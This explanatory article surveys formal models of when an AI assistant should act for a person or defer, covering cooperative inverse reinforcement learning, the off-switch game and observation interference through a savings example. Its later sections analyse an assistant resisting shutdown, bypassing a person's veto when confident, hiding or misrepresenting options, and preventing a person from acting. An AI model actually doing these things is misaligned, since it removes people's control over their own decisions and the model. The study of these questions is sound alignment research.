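# Formal models of when an assistant should act for a person or preserve the person's choice

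## What do these models describe?

Formal models of assistance describe a person and an assistant who work on the same task but know different things. The assistant can act for the person, often faster or with better information, but has to work out what she wants from what she does and says. Each model specifies what the assistant can observe, what it may do and what counts as doing well. A researcher can then derive when the assistant should step in and when it should leave a decision to her. Economists study a related problem, called the principal–agent problem, in which an employer looks for incentives that make an employee serve the employer's profit. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) notes that an employee has desires of his own, whereas with a machine the problem comes entirely from its not knowing what the person values.

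One example will serve throughout. A woman saves 200 dollars a month, and each month the money goes into either a safe fund or a risky one. Her assistant can see her accounts and place orders. One evening she tells it, "from now on, you decide." That is a takeover request, a stated request that the assistant make a class of future decisions in her place. The assistant could respond in five ways:

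- act, by placing this month's order itself;
- ask her something first, such as when she will need the money;
- advise, by recommending a fund and leaving the order to her;
- do nothing, and watch what she chooses;
- accept the standing request, and choose the fund every month from now on.

### From one month to many

The example starts with a single month and uses invented figures. The safe fund gains her 1 dollar. The risky fund gains 20 dollars with probability 0.6 and loses 20 with probability 0.4, for an average gain of 4. Which fund is better for her depends on how much she minds a loss. A reward function is a rule that gives each situation or action a number for how good it is for the person. Hers might add 1 for each dollar gained and subtract θ (theta) for each dollar lost. Here θ is the reward parameter, the unknown quantity that determines which reward function is hers. If θ is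 1, the risky fund scores 4 and beats the safe one, which scores 1. If θ is 2, the risky fund scores 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 40 = −4, and the safe fund is better for her. This comparison follows the textbook principle in artint.info's *12.2 One-Off Decisions* that a rational agent making a one-step decision takes the action with the highest expected utility.

Someone saving for a house makes a series of decisions, and each month's choice changes what she has to work with the next month. The standard tool for such sequences is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines an MDP by four parts: a set of states (such as her two balances and the months left until she buys), a set of actions (safe or risky), a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after each action in each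 state, and a reward function that scores each action in each state. "Markov" means that the next state is assumed to depend only on the present state and action, so the state must include anything from the past that still matters. For example, if last spring's crash still frightens her, the state must include that fear as well as her balances.

A policy is a rule that names an action for every state, for example "risky until five years before the house, safe after that". The best policy earns the highest expected total reward. Because the months may run on without end, modellers usually make later rewards count for less, by means of a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

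value of a policy = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

where rₜ is the reward t months from now and E marks an average over chance. With γ at 0.99 a month, a reward one year off counts for 89 percent of the same reward today, and one ten years off for 30 percent. The sum can also stand for a process that has a chance of 1 − γ of stopping at each step.

In an MDP the decision-maker always knows the state, but the savings assistant can read the balances and not θ. Its situation is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the decision-maker receives observations and keeps a belief, meaning a probability for each state it might be in. Kaelbling and colleagues stress that a POMDP does not distinguish actions that change the world from actions that gather information. The assistant therefore compares asking and ordering on the same scale.

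In the savings example, suppose the assistant thinks θ = 1 and θ = 2 are equally likely. The risky fund then scores 0 on average, so without asking, the assistant does best to choose the safe fund, which scores 1. If it asks and she answers truthfully, it will choose the risky fund half the time, scoring 4, and the safe fund the other half, scoring 1, for an average of 2.5. Asking therefore raises the average score by 1.5, and the assistant should ask if answering is less trouble to her than that. If it is already 90 percent sure that θ = 2, asking raises the average by only 0.3.

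### Reading wants from choices

The assistant could become 90 percent sure without asking by looking at her record. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2019) contrasts reinforcement learning, which starts from a reward function and searches for good behaviour, with inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for the reward function that best explains observed behaviour. The assistant should not adopt that function as its own. A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should learn that she wants coffee, but, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues remark, nobody wants the robot to want coffee. A record also rarely identifies a single reward function. If she never errs and always picks the safe fund, every θ above 1.375 fits equally well.

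She does err, of course. Most of the models therefore treat the person as noisily rational: she chooses better options more often than worse ones, but not always the best. The usual formula is

P(a | s, θ) = exp(β·Q(s, a; θ)) / Σₐ′ exp(β·Q(s, a′; θ))

Q(s, a; θ) is the value to her of taking action a in state s and choosing well afterwards. The sum in the denominator runs over all her options, so that the probabilities add to 1. β measures how reliable she is. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she becomes almost certain to pick the best option. For any β above zero, she makes large mistakes less often than small ones, and chooses two options of nearly equal value about equally often. Statisticians call this a Boltzmann distribution.

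In the savings example, if each month is a separate choice and β = 0.2, she picks the safe fund with probability 0.73 when θ = 2 and 0.35 when θ = 1. An assistant that starts at even odds raises its probability that θ = 2 to 67 percent after one safe choice and to 90 percent after three in a row. With β = 1, one safe choice raises it to 95 percent, while with β = 0.02, three in a row raise it only to 56 percent. How much the assistant can learn from her choices therefore depends heavily on how reliable it assumes she is.

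The formula covers random slips but not consistent mistakes. If she wrongly believes that the risky fund charges a large fee, she will choose the safe fund every month, and the assistant will conclude that she hates losses. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* allows for such mistakes by modelling people as rational given their own beliefs about the task, which may be wrong. People seem to face the same problem when they interpret each other's behaviour. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) proposed that people infer others' goals and beliefs by assuming that others plan approximately rationally and reasoning backwards from their actions.

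### Fern and colleagues' model of assistance

Early computer assistants mostly handled one job each, such as prompting people with dementia through the steps of washing their hands. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues presented a general framework in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (2007) and extended it in a 2014 journal article of the same title. In their model, a person picks a goal from a finite list, such as a dish to cook or a folder to open, and works towards it. The assistant sees the state of the world and the person's actions, but not the goal. The two take turns, and the assistant may do nothing on its turn. All rewards are defined from the person's point of view. The 2014 article calls this a hidden-goal MDP, meaning a POMDP in which only the goal is hidden.

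On each round the assistant does two things. It first updates its belief about the goal g after seeing her take action a in state s:

new P(g) ∝ old P(g) × π(a | s, g)

Here π(a | s, g) is the probability that she would take that action if g were her goal, and the sign ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add to 1. The assistant first computes π from the noisily rational rule, then adjusts it to her habits after watching her for a while. To choose how to help, it scores each possible piece of help by how well it would serve each goal, weighted by the probability it assigns to that goal, and picks the one with the highest score. This rule is short-sighted because it treats all doubt about the goal as if it will vanish one step later. It therefore assigns no value to learning the goal, so the question worth 1.5 in the savings example would score 0. When the belief is spread over many goals,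 the assistant often does nothing.

Finding the assistant's best policy exactly is PSPACE-complete, even when every action has a certain outcome, so no known method stays fast as the problem grows. *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* (Fern and Tadepalli, 2010) therefore studies a narrower version, the helper-action model. In this model, the person is competent on her own, she always notices and uses help that suits her goal, and unhelpful offers leave her no worse off. The assistant's regret is the number of offers she turns down, because an assistant that knew her goal would never have an offer refused.

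For this narrower problem, Fern and Tadepalli proved that a simple short-sighted policy has an expected regret no greater than the entropy of the goal distribution, which measures in bits how uncertain the goal is at the outset. The policy keeps a list of goals that fit what the person has done so far, and offers the help that suits the largest share of them by prior probability. If she refuses and does something else, the goals that remain are ones that suit her action but not the offer. Their share can't exceed the share that the offer suited, because the assistant would then have offered to do what she did. Each refusal therefore removes at least half of the remaining probability, so there can be at most three refusals with eight equally likely goals, and at most nine with a thousand. They also built a task on which every policy, however far-sighted, has an expected regret of at least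 half the base-2 logarithm of the number of goals, so the simple policy's guarantee is within a factor of two of the best possible.

The savings assistant only partly meets those conditions. Its user loses nothing by ignoring a recommendation, so the guarantee could apply to an assistant that advises her, provided she recognises good advice. It does not apply to an assistant that moves the money, because a wrong order can cost her 20 dollars.

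Fern and colleagues tested close variants of the short-sighted rule on twelve graduate students in computer science. In the first game, each student crossed a grid of rooms to fetch wood, food or gold while the assistant opened doors. The assistant cut the students' actions by 51 to 55 percent, depending on the variant. Opening doors at random would have cut them by 25 percent, and an assistant that knew the goal would have cut them by 78 percent. In the second game, the students cooked one of eight recipes. The assistant could fetch, mix and heat, but not pour, because pouring was irreversible. It cut the students' actions by 54 and 64 percent. These reductions are relative to the fewest actions a perfect player would need alone, so if anything they understate the help. A third test used 810 real requests to open or save a file, but with a simulated user. The user needed an average of 1.23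 clicks with the model, compared with 1.37 with an existing folder predictor.

These results concern effort. The experimenters assigned the goals from a list the assistant already had, and nobody's goal changed partway through. In the model, the person is also unaware of the assistant, so she never deliberately teaches it. Within these limits, the 2014 article by Fern and colleagues does address takeover, saying "it makes sense for the assistant to try to completely replace the human" if both can take exactly the same actions and the assistant's take negligible effort by comparison. The assistant must still infer her goal first. Both conditions roughly hold for choosing a fund.

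### What she says, what she wants, what she would want

Her sentence, "from now on, you decide", has no special status in that model. A modeller could add it as another of her actions, but would then have to specify what it reveals, and it might reveal three different things.

Her stated want is what she literally asks for, which is that the assistant choose the fund every month, with no end date. Her current want is what she is actually after when she speaks. Perhaps she has had a bad week, would like one less chore, and has not thought about next year. Her reflective want is what she would want after thinking the matter over with the relevant facts. She might then let the assistant choose in ordinary months but make the decision herself once she is close to buying the house.

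Stated and current wants differ when people express themselves badly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. Current and reflective wants can differ even when she says exactly what she means. A model with a single, fixed θ can represent only one of these three wants, and the evidence does not determine which one. Her past orders mostly show what she wanted when she placed them. Neither the orders nor her sentence directly shows what she would think after studying the figures for an hour.

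### Four rules for the assistant

How the assistant responds to her request depends on the rule it follows. An obedient assistant does what she says she wants. She told it to decide, so it decides, and if she withdraws the request in March, it stops then.

An assistant that maximises inferred reward uses her words and her record as evidence about θ, then takes whichever of the five choices has the highest expected reward. It may accept the request, ask a question first, or keep advising her. Fern and colleagues' assistant works this way, as does the assistant in an assistance game, where the person and the assistant share a reward function that only the person knows.

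An assistant that maximises options does not need to estimate θ. It favours whatever leaves the most outcomes within her reach. One measure of this is empowerment, which is how much her actions can determine what happens later, in bits. Given the request, the assistant would compare what she could still bring about after handing over the decision with what she can bring about now. Fern and Tadepalli mention a similar strategy of taking actions that help with many possible goals at once.

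The last rule is to respect a limit. The assistant may pursue her inferred reward or some other aim, but only through plans that satisfy a hard constraint, a condition that a plan must meet whatever it would gain by breaking it. For the savings, the constraint might be that the delegation stays revocable, meaning that she can end it on any day, in practice as well as on paper. The assistant could then accept her request, but it could not lock her money into a ten-year product she cannot leave, even if it had the best expected return.

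## How does an assistance game decide when to help?

The person in Fern and colleagues' model never deliberately teaches the assistant. In an assistance game she is a second player, who may choose her actions partly to inform it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who call the game cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), define it by eight elements:

- S, the states of the world;
- Aᴾ, the person's actions, such as ordering a fund or answering a question;
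- Aᴬ, the assistant's actions, such as ordering, asking, recommending or doing nothing;
- T, the transition function, which now depends on both parties' actions;
- Θ, the set of possible reward parameters, which in the savings example are 1 and 2;
- R(s, aᴾ, aᴬ; θ), the reward, which can depend on the state and on what each party does;
- P₀, the probability of each starting combination of state and θ, which both parties know;
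- γ, the discount factor.

The game starts with a state and a θ drawn at random from P₀. The person sees θ, which stays fixed throughout the game, but the assistant does not. At every step, both see the current state, act simultaneously, see what the other did, and receive the same reward. The assistant's policy can use everything it has observed so far, which does not include the reward. The definition doesn't require the person to teach or the assistant to learn, but they have a reason to do so because both receive more reward when the assistant is better informed.

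### From two players to one planner

Planning for two players with private information is usually very hard, because each has to allow for everything the other may have seen. General methods take time that grows doubly exponentially with the size of the problem. An assistance game is easier because the only private information is θ, which the person learns once, at the start.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to replace the two players with one imaginary coordinator, who sees the states and both parties' actions but not θ. At each step the coordinator gives the assistant an action and gives the person a rule to apply to her own θ, such as "order the risky fund if your θ is 1 and the safe one if it is 2". The coordinator therefore faces an ordinary POMDP whose hidden states are pairs of a world state and a θ. Every pair of policies in the game has a counterpart in this POMDP with the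 same score, so some optimal pair depends on the history only through the assistant's current belief about θ.

The coordinator's problem can still be large. With two funds, there are four possible rules to give her if θ has two values and 1,024 if it has ten. The construction also assumes that both parties agree on how they will play before she learns θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this clearly infeasible in reality, and a woman who has just installed a savings app has made no such agreement with it.

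A modeller can avoid the second difficulty by assuming a fixed rule for the person's behaviour, such as the noisily rational one. Finding the assistant's best policy then means solving a single-player POMDP, as Shah and colleagues showed in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020).

### Acting, asking and waiting

Leaving out the world state for brevity, the best policy in that POMDP satisfies

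V(b) = max over aᴬ of { E[reward now] + γ·E[V(b′)] }

Here b is the assistant's current belief about θ, and b′ is its belief after it sees what she does next. The first term is the action's immediate reward. The second is the reward the assistant can get later, which is larger when the action leads her to reveal something useful. The formula therefore assigns a value to watching her choose, as it does to ordering and asking.

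Suppose the assistant must plan twelve months of savings. It again starts at even odds between θ = 1 and θ = 2, and it assumes that she chooses with β = 0.2. Without discounting, four simple plans score as follows.

| Plan | Average score over twelve months |
|---|---|
| Order the safe fund every month | 12.0 |
| Leave every order to her | 15.6 |
| Watch five of her orders, then take over | 19.3 |
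| Ask her once, then take over | 30.0, less the trouble of answering |

Even in the first month, leaving the order to her is better than acting (1.30 against 1), because she knows θ and the assistant does not. This holds only if she is fairly reliable. If β were 0.02, her own choice would average only 0.58, and the assistant would do better to order the safe fund.

The length of the delegation also matters. The question that was worth 1.5 for a single order is worth 18 if the answer guides twelve, so a question that would be a nuisance for one order can be well worth asking when she hands over a whole year. If the burden of answering somehow exceeded 10.7, the assistant should watch her for five months instead.

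### When the reward ignores who decides

Once the assistant knows θ, it should take over, because it earns 2.5 a month on average by placing the orders, while she would earn 1.3 by placing them herself. Her request doesn't affect this comparison, because the reward counts dollars gained and lost and has no term for who chose the fund. Even if she had never said "from now on, you decide", an assistant that could place orders and had learned θ some other way would still score more by taking over.

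The definition allows such a term because R takes both parties' actions as inputs. Suppose she gains an extra v in each month that she places the order. Leaving the choice entirely to her is then better than taking over when v exceeds 1.2. If she reliably follows advice, advising is better still. It yields 2.5 + v, which is more than taking over yields for any v above zero.

The assistant would have to learn v along with the rest of θ, and her past orders are little help. She placed them all herself because nobody else could, so they fit a v of zero as well as a v of ten. Her request is better evidence, and it suggests that v is low, at least on the evening she makes it.

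### Why the person teaches

So far the person has chosen as she would if nobody were watching, but she can often do better by considering what the assistant will infer from her choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a small example in which a person wants paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ to her and each staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. She first makes two items, in any combination. The assistant watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

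Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her, and one of each is worth 1. An expert who ignored the assistant would make two staples. An assistant that expects such an expert would conclude that θ is below 0.5, act on the average of the remaining values, 0.25, and make 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, the assistant makes 50 of each, which are worth 50 to her. She loses 0.02 on the items she makes and gains 4.1 on the items the assistant makes.

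The same sacrifice is worthwhile for every θ between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly 0.45 to 0.55. An assistant that expects her to play this way should infer from one of each that θ is somewhere near the middle, whereas an observer who assumes she is a pure expert would infer that it is exactly 0.5. Later papers call her behavior pedagogic, because she picks actions partly for what they convey, and the assistant's behavior pragmatic, because it takes this into account when interpreting them.

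Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in a simulated navigation task. A simulated person steered a robot around a grid for the first half of the time. The robot then started from a random place and acted alone, using the reward function it had inferred. An expert demonstrator steered the robot to the best spot and kept it there. A teaching demonstrator gave up some reward to make the route resemble what the robot would expect under the true reward function. In the paper's illustrated example, this route visited both good areas.

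Teaching reduced the robot's regret, which is the reward it lost compared with a robot that knew the true reward. This result came from 500 randomly drawn reward parameters, with rewards built from either 3 or 10 features of the grid. Teaching also improved two other measures of how closely the robot had recovered the reward. Regret was lowest when the robot assumed the person was moderately reliable. A robot that expected random behaviour learned nothing, while one that expected perfect behaviour could not tell apart the many reward functions that predicted the same route. The experiment involved no real people, so it shows that teaching helps the robot learn but not whether people actually teach.

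### One round of reading each other

A literal-minded assistant can be wrong even when behaviour is perfectly consistent. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows this with a person and a robot who build a shape from four blocks. Two are already stacked. One possible target needs two more at the side, while the other needs one at the side and one on top. The person places a block, then the robot does.

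Suppose she wants both blocks at the side, and the robot gives that target a prior probability b. She places one block at the side, which is the only good move for her target but one of two equally good moves for the other. A robot that assumes she is an expert acting alone therefore raises the probability of her target to at most 2b/(1 + b). If b was 0.2, it rises only to 0.33, and the robot finishes the wrong shape. Whenever b is below a third, she cannot prevent this, however rational the robot takes her to be.

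The remedy is for the person and the robot to reason about each other in turn. A person who anticipates the literal robot strictly prefers to play "side" for the first target and "top" for the second. A robot that anticipates that person becomes certain of the target after one block. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives the best possible joint play if each goal ends up with its own signals and signalling leaves the person no worse off. Checking these conditions takes time proportional to the number of goals times the number of each party's actions, so a computer can do it during the interaction.

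The proof concerns the limit of perfect rationality, and the paper's tests are computations without human participants. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge an older worry that a pragmatic robot is more sensitive to whether the person intends to teach. They reply that it responds more strongly to her actions and so gives her more control. The worry still applies in their own example, where someone who wants the second shape and is not thinking about signals will place her block at the side half the time. When she does, the pragmatic robot will infer the wrong target with certainty.

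### Learning first and acting afterwards

The obvious alternative to an assistance game is to learn the person's reward function first and then maximise it. *Post mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper 7 years later* describes one such plan, a naive one that people once considered for AI alignment. The plan was to infer human values from a vast record of behaviour, such as the internet, and then train a system to maximise them. Assistance games were a response to some of that plan's problems.

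Shah and colleagues compare the two approaches by treating reward learning as a restricted assistance game in which all communication comes before any action. An unrestricted assistant can do everything the restricted one can, and it can also alternate between communicating and acting. Suppose this month's order is due at midnight and the woman is asleep. The assistant can buy the safe fund tonight and ask about her attitude to losses tomorrow, before the next order. A system that must finish learning before it acts has to either miss the deadline or make a permanent decision based on what it already knows.

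An assistant that mixes the phases, planning its questions and orders together, can also identify which questions to skip. In the savings example, the safe fund is better for every θ above 1.375, so learning whether θ is 2 or 3 would not change any order, and the assistant gives that question a value of zero. A learner that aims only to estimate θ accurately might well ask it.

This flexibility makes the computation much harder because the assistant has to plan over beliefs. For years, researchers managed this only in tiny worlds with around ten possible goals.

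### Solving larger games

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, tackled a far bigger assistance game. A person builds a house in a version of the video game Minecraft, on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, and the assistant helps without seeing the plan. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns 1 point, and each wrong one loses 1 point, whether the person or the assistant makes it.

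A standard trial-and-error method, proximal policy optimisation, failed here. An untrained assistant places most blocks incorrectly, so the assistant learned to build almost nothing. The best of four variants contributed only 7 percent of the house. In AssistanceZero, one neural network predicts both the house and the person's next move, and a separate search procedure uses those predictions to look ahead and choose the assistant's actions. With the same simulated person, this assistant built 27 percent of the house and cut the person's building actions from 200 to 158.

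How the person was simulated mattered a great deal. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of human play with recordings of real players. A model close to the noisily rational formula predicted people's moves far worse than models that imitated the recordings. It also built too fast, finishing 99 percent of a house in ten minutes, while people finished 80 percent. Pure imitation finished only about 40 percent. The researchers chose a model that combined imitation with some planning, which predicted moves well and built at nearly the human pace.

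Participants then built the same house five times: once for practice and then, in random order, alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to copy an expert helper, and with the human expert. On a five-point scale, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 on average, the copying assistant's at 1.7 and the expert's at 4.0. AssistanceZero also significantly reduced the number of actions they needed. When a participant broke one or two wrong blocks, it would remove others like them. This is good evidence that assistance games can work at scale, but in this task every block was plainly right or wrong and the builder had a blueprint to follow, whereas there is no blueprint for managing her savings.

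The researchers tried rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, to give the struggling trial-and-error method a clearer signal. They warn in a footnote that this variant no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the person from acting so that it could do the work itself. The assistant doesn't have that particular motive when it and the person share a reward.

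AssistanceZero has no performance guarantee. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) provides one for a simpler repeated game. In each round, the person has a θ, which may be new, and takes an action. The assistant sees her action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. Unlike in the original game, the assistant sees that reward. The benchmark is the fixed pair of policies that would have performed best in hindsight.

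An assistant's policy in this game works like a menu. Each entry pairs something she might do with the assistant's response, and she picks the entry that suits her θ. Adding an entry helps less when the menu already has many good ones. This property is called submodularity, and problems that have it can be solved approximately with fast methods. With these methods, the pair earns at least 1 − 1/e (about 63 percent) of the benchmark, minus a shortfall whose average per round approaches zero as rounds accumulate. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a better fraction with a similarly shrinking shortfall unless RP and NP, two classes of computational problems that most researchers believe are different, are the same.

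The total shortfall grows with the number of rounds T as T^(3/4), ignoring logarithms, so halving the average takes about sixteen times as many rounds. If the person and the assistant agree beforehand on a code she can use to announce a new policy through her actions, the total grows as T^(1/2), and four times as many rounds are enough. Both rates are slow for a decision made monthly. The guarantee also requires the person to run a learning algorithm. The sequence of θs must not depend on what the assistant does, so the guarantee doesn't cover a person whose attitude to risk changes because of how her assistant has been investing.

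### What the assistant lets her see

All these games assume that both parties see the same state, but an assistant that reads every fund's documents will know things that the person it assists does not. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) asked whether an assistant with exactly the same reward as the person would ever have reason to hide information from her. They count an action as interference if it gives her a less informative view than another action with the same effects on the world and on the reward.

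In some assistance games, every optimal pair of policies provably includes the assistant interfering with what the person observes. In one example, a person lists the available versions of a software package and installs one. The assistant knows which versions will work with her other software, but can tell her only by removing entries from the list. The best policy is to remove every version that would fail. Whichever remaining version she picks will then work, even if she assumes the list is complete.

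This seems to contradict a classic result in decision theory, that free information never makes a lone decision-maker worse off. Emmons and colleagues resolve the conflict by considering the assistant's whole policy. If she knows that it removes exactly the versions that fail, she learns more from a shortened list than from a full one. They prove that in some optimal pair of policies, the assistant never interferes in this wider sense. The need to remove entries also disappears if the assistant can tell her what it knows, for free and in a form she can use. A savings assistant can talk to her, so it has only a weak reason of this kind to hide funds. Emmons and colleagues caution, though, that explanations take time and people sometimes misunderstand them.

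If she always picks whatever looks best right now, the assistant may also have a reason to misrepresent her options, because it may learn more from her choices that way. In one example, it makes two similar computers look like different kinds to find out which kind she prefers. This reason for interfering also disappears once she and the assistant can communicate freely.

The other reason is her own error. Suppose one of two commands is better, by either 1 or 7 points with equal probability, and she chooses by the noisily rational formula with β = 1. With a full manual, she knows the exact gap and averages 3.86 points. With a summary that identifies only the better command, she treats every gap as 4 and averages 3.93, because she errs less often when the gap is actually 1. Neither party has private information here, so talking would not remove the incentive. The result depends heavily on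 the formula's assumption that people err more when less is at stake.

Emmons and colleagues measured the trade-off in a simulated choice among five products, each with one quality that only the person could see and one that the assistant might see. When the assistant had no private information, every product it hid made her worse off on average. Hiding products helped her more as the assistant's private information increased. When she chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five, which in effect made the choice for her. A savings assistant with a similarly low estimate of her reliability could show her a single fund and let her place the order. A reward that added v for every order she placed herself would still add the full v for that order.

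## When does an uncertain assistant leave the decision to the person?

In an assistance game, the assistant takes over once it knows what the person wants. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies what the assistant should do before then by reducing the problem to a single decision. The paper addresses the concern that machines might prevent people from switching them off. A machine doesn't need a survival instinct to do this, because it can hardly achieve any goal once it is off.

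In the off-switch game, the assistant has one action in mind and moves first. It can:

- act at once, without giving the person a chance to stop it;
- propose the action and wait, so that she can either allow it or switch the assistant off;
- switch itself off.

The action is worth u to the person, and switching off is worth 0. She knows u, but the assistant has only a probability for each possible value. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) points out that the game fits any decision an assistant could leave to a person, even without a literal switch.

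In the savings example, suppose the action is ordering the risky fund, and the money goes into the safe fund if nobody orders. Then u is how much better the risky fund is for her than the safe one. Suppose now, with simpler figures, that the assistant believes the risky fund is better for her by 10 with probability 0.6 and worse by 10 with probability 0.4. These probabilities describe its uncertainty about her, such as whether she will need the money soon, not about the market.

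Suppose first that she never errs. She allows the order when u is positive and stops it when u is negative, so she ends up with max(u, 0), the larger of u and 0. Deferring is therefore worth E[max(u, 0)], acting is worth E[u], and switching off is worth 0. The main theorem is that deferring is never the worse choice:

E[max(u, 0)] ≥ max(E[u], 0)

The proof is that max(u, 0) is never less than u or 0, so its average is at least E[u] and at least 0. If the assistant gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad, deferring is strictly better than both alternatives. In the savings example, deferring is worth 6 and acting is worth 2. The difference of 4 is the 0.4 chance of a bad order times the 10 points she saves by stopping it.

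The theorem requires her decision to depend on u. A shutdown caused by lightning would not meet this condition, because it would stop good and bad orders alike. If the order went ahead with probability 0.6 regardless of u, waiting would be worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, less than the expected value of 2 from acting, so the assistant would do better to act.

### How reliable does she have to be?

Now suppose that she makes the wrong call with probability e, whether the order is good or bad for her. She then allows a good order with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e:

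value of deferring = 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

Acting is still worth 2, so deferring is better when e is below 0.4. The threshold falls as the assistant becomes more confident that the risky fund is better for her.

| Assistant's confidence | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Deferring is better while e is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2 | 6 − 10e | 0.40 |
| 0.80 | 6 | 8 − 10e | 0.20 |
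| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 − 10e | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 − 10e | 0.01 |

When the possible gain and loss are equal, the assistant should defer to the person exactly when she is less likely to be wrong than it is. If she errs 10 percent of the time, the assistant should leave the decision to her when it is 60 or 80 percent sure but not when it is 95 percent sure, even though her judgement has not changed.

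Bayes' rule gives the same threshold. The assistant asks only when a refusal would change its decision. If e is 0.1 and the assistant is 60 percent sure that the order is right, a refusal from her lowers its confidence to 14 percent, and it would agree that the order was a mistake. If it starts at 95 percent, a refusal lowers its confidence only to 68 percent, so it would still want to place the order.

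Unequal stakes move the threshold. If she would lose 50 instead of 10 from a wrong order, an assistant that is 95 percent sure should defer as long as her error rate e is below about 0.21. When the possible loss is large, the assistant may therefore need to leave her the veto even if it is much less likely to err than she is.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model her errors with the noisily rational formula. With β = 0.2, as in the earlier examples, she makes the wrong call on a 10-point difference 12 percent of the time, so she keeps the decision until the assistant is 88 percent sure. They also derive a general expression for the case where the assistant's belief about u is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of deferring over the better of the two alternatives is

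σ² × E[π′(u)] − |μ| × P(override)

Here π(u) is the probability that she allows an action worth u, and π′(u) is how steeply that probability rises with u. The first term is what the assistant gains because she is more likely to allow better actions. It is large when the assistant is very unsure about u and her decisions respond strongly to u. The second term is the loss that overrides, her decisions that go against the assistant's best guess, would cause if they happened at random.

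Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone as an example of when an assistant should not defer. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do, and the toddler could hardly tell if it was driving badly. They conclude that it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. An assistant that is completely certain of u should defer only to a person who never errs, and even then it gains nothing by deferring.

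### Cautious people and compliant people

A person may be much better at stopping bad orders than at allowing good ones, or the reverse. Wängberg and colleagues allow for this, and they drop the assumption of a normal distribution. They reduce the problem to five numbers:

value of deferring = p·r₊·G − (1 − p)·(1 − r₋)·L

The probability that the order is good for her is p. G is the average gain if it is good, and L is the average loss if it is bad. She allows a good order with probability r₊ and stops a bad one with probability r₋. Since acting is worth pG − (1 − p)L, deferring is better than acting when

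(1 − p)·r₋·L > p·(1 − r₊)·G

The left side is the loss she prevents by stopping bad orders. The right side is the gain she forgoes by stopping good ones.

Suppose a good order gains 10 (G) and a bad one loses 10 (L). A cautious saver stops every bad order but also 30 percent of the good ones, while a compliant saver allows every good order but stops only 10 percent of the bad ones. When the assistant is 60 percent sure an order is good, acting is worth 2, deferring to the cautious saver is worth 4.2, and deferring to the compliant one is worth 2.4, so it defers to both. At 95 percent, acting is worth 9, while deferring is worth 6.65 with the cautious saver and 9.05 with the compliant one. The assistant therefore bypasses the saver who objects often and still consults the one who rarely objects. If the compliant saver approved everything, deferring and acting would be worth the same, because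 asking her would never change the outcome.

The formula from Wängberg and colleagues multiplies averages, which is exact only if the person's chance of erring on a good order does not depend on how good it is, and similarly for bad orders. They present their result as valid for any pattern of errors, but a noisily rational person errs less when more is at stake, so the formula undervalues deferring to her.

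### When each knows something the other does not

The models so far assume that the person knows everything relevant to u. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2025), Garber, Subramani and colleagues let each party have private information, and find that the best plan can have the assistant bypass a person who never makes a mistake.

In the main example, a person wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The assistant writes code that suits one of the two versions, again with equal probability, and only the assistant knows which. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0.

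| | Old-style code | New-style code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person has to decide whether to run the code without knowing its type. On version 1.0, running it is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth 2, so she agrees. The overall average payoff is 1.

The pair can do better if the assistant runs old-style code at once and waits only when the code is new-style. Old-style code is worth 1 on average. When the assistant waits, she can infer that the code is new-style, so she refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, for an average of 2.5. The overall average is 1.75, the best possible. Waiting signals the code's style here, but it would carry no information if the assistant always waited.

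Garber and colleagues prove that the original result still holds if the assistant knows nothing useful that the person doesn't, so always waiting for the person to decide is among the best plans. If the person knows nothing useful that the assistant doesn't, never waiting is among the best plans.

Between those extremes, giving her more information can lead the assistant to leave fewer decisions to her. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always waits if she knows only the first digit of the version number. If she knows the full number, the best plan is for the assistant to run one type of code immediately and wait only with the other. She is still better off, because the average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33. Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases arise outside constructed examples.

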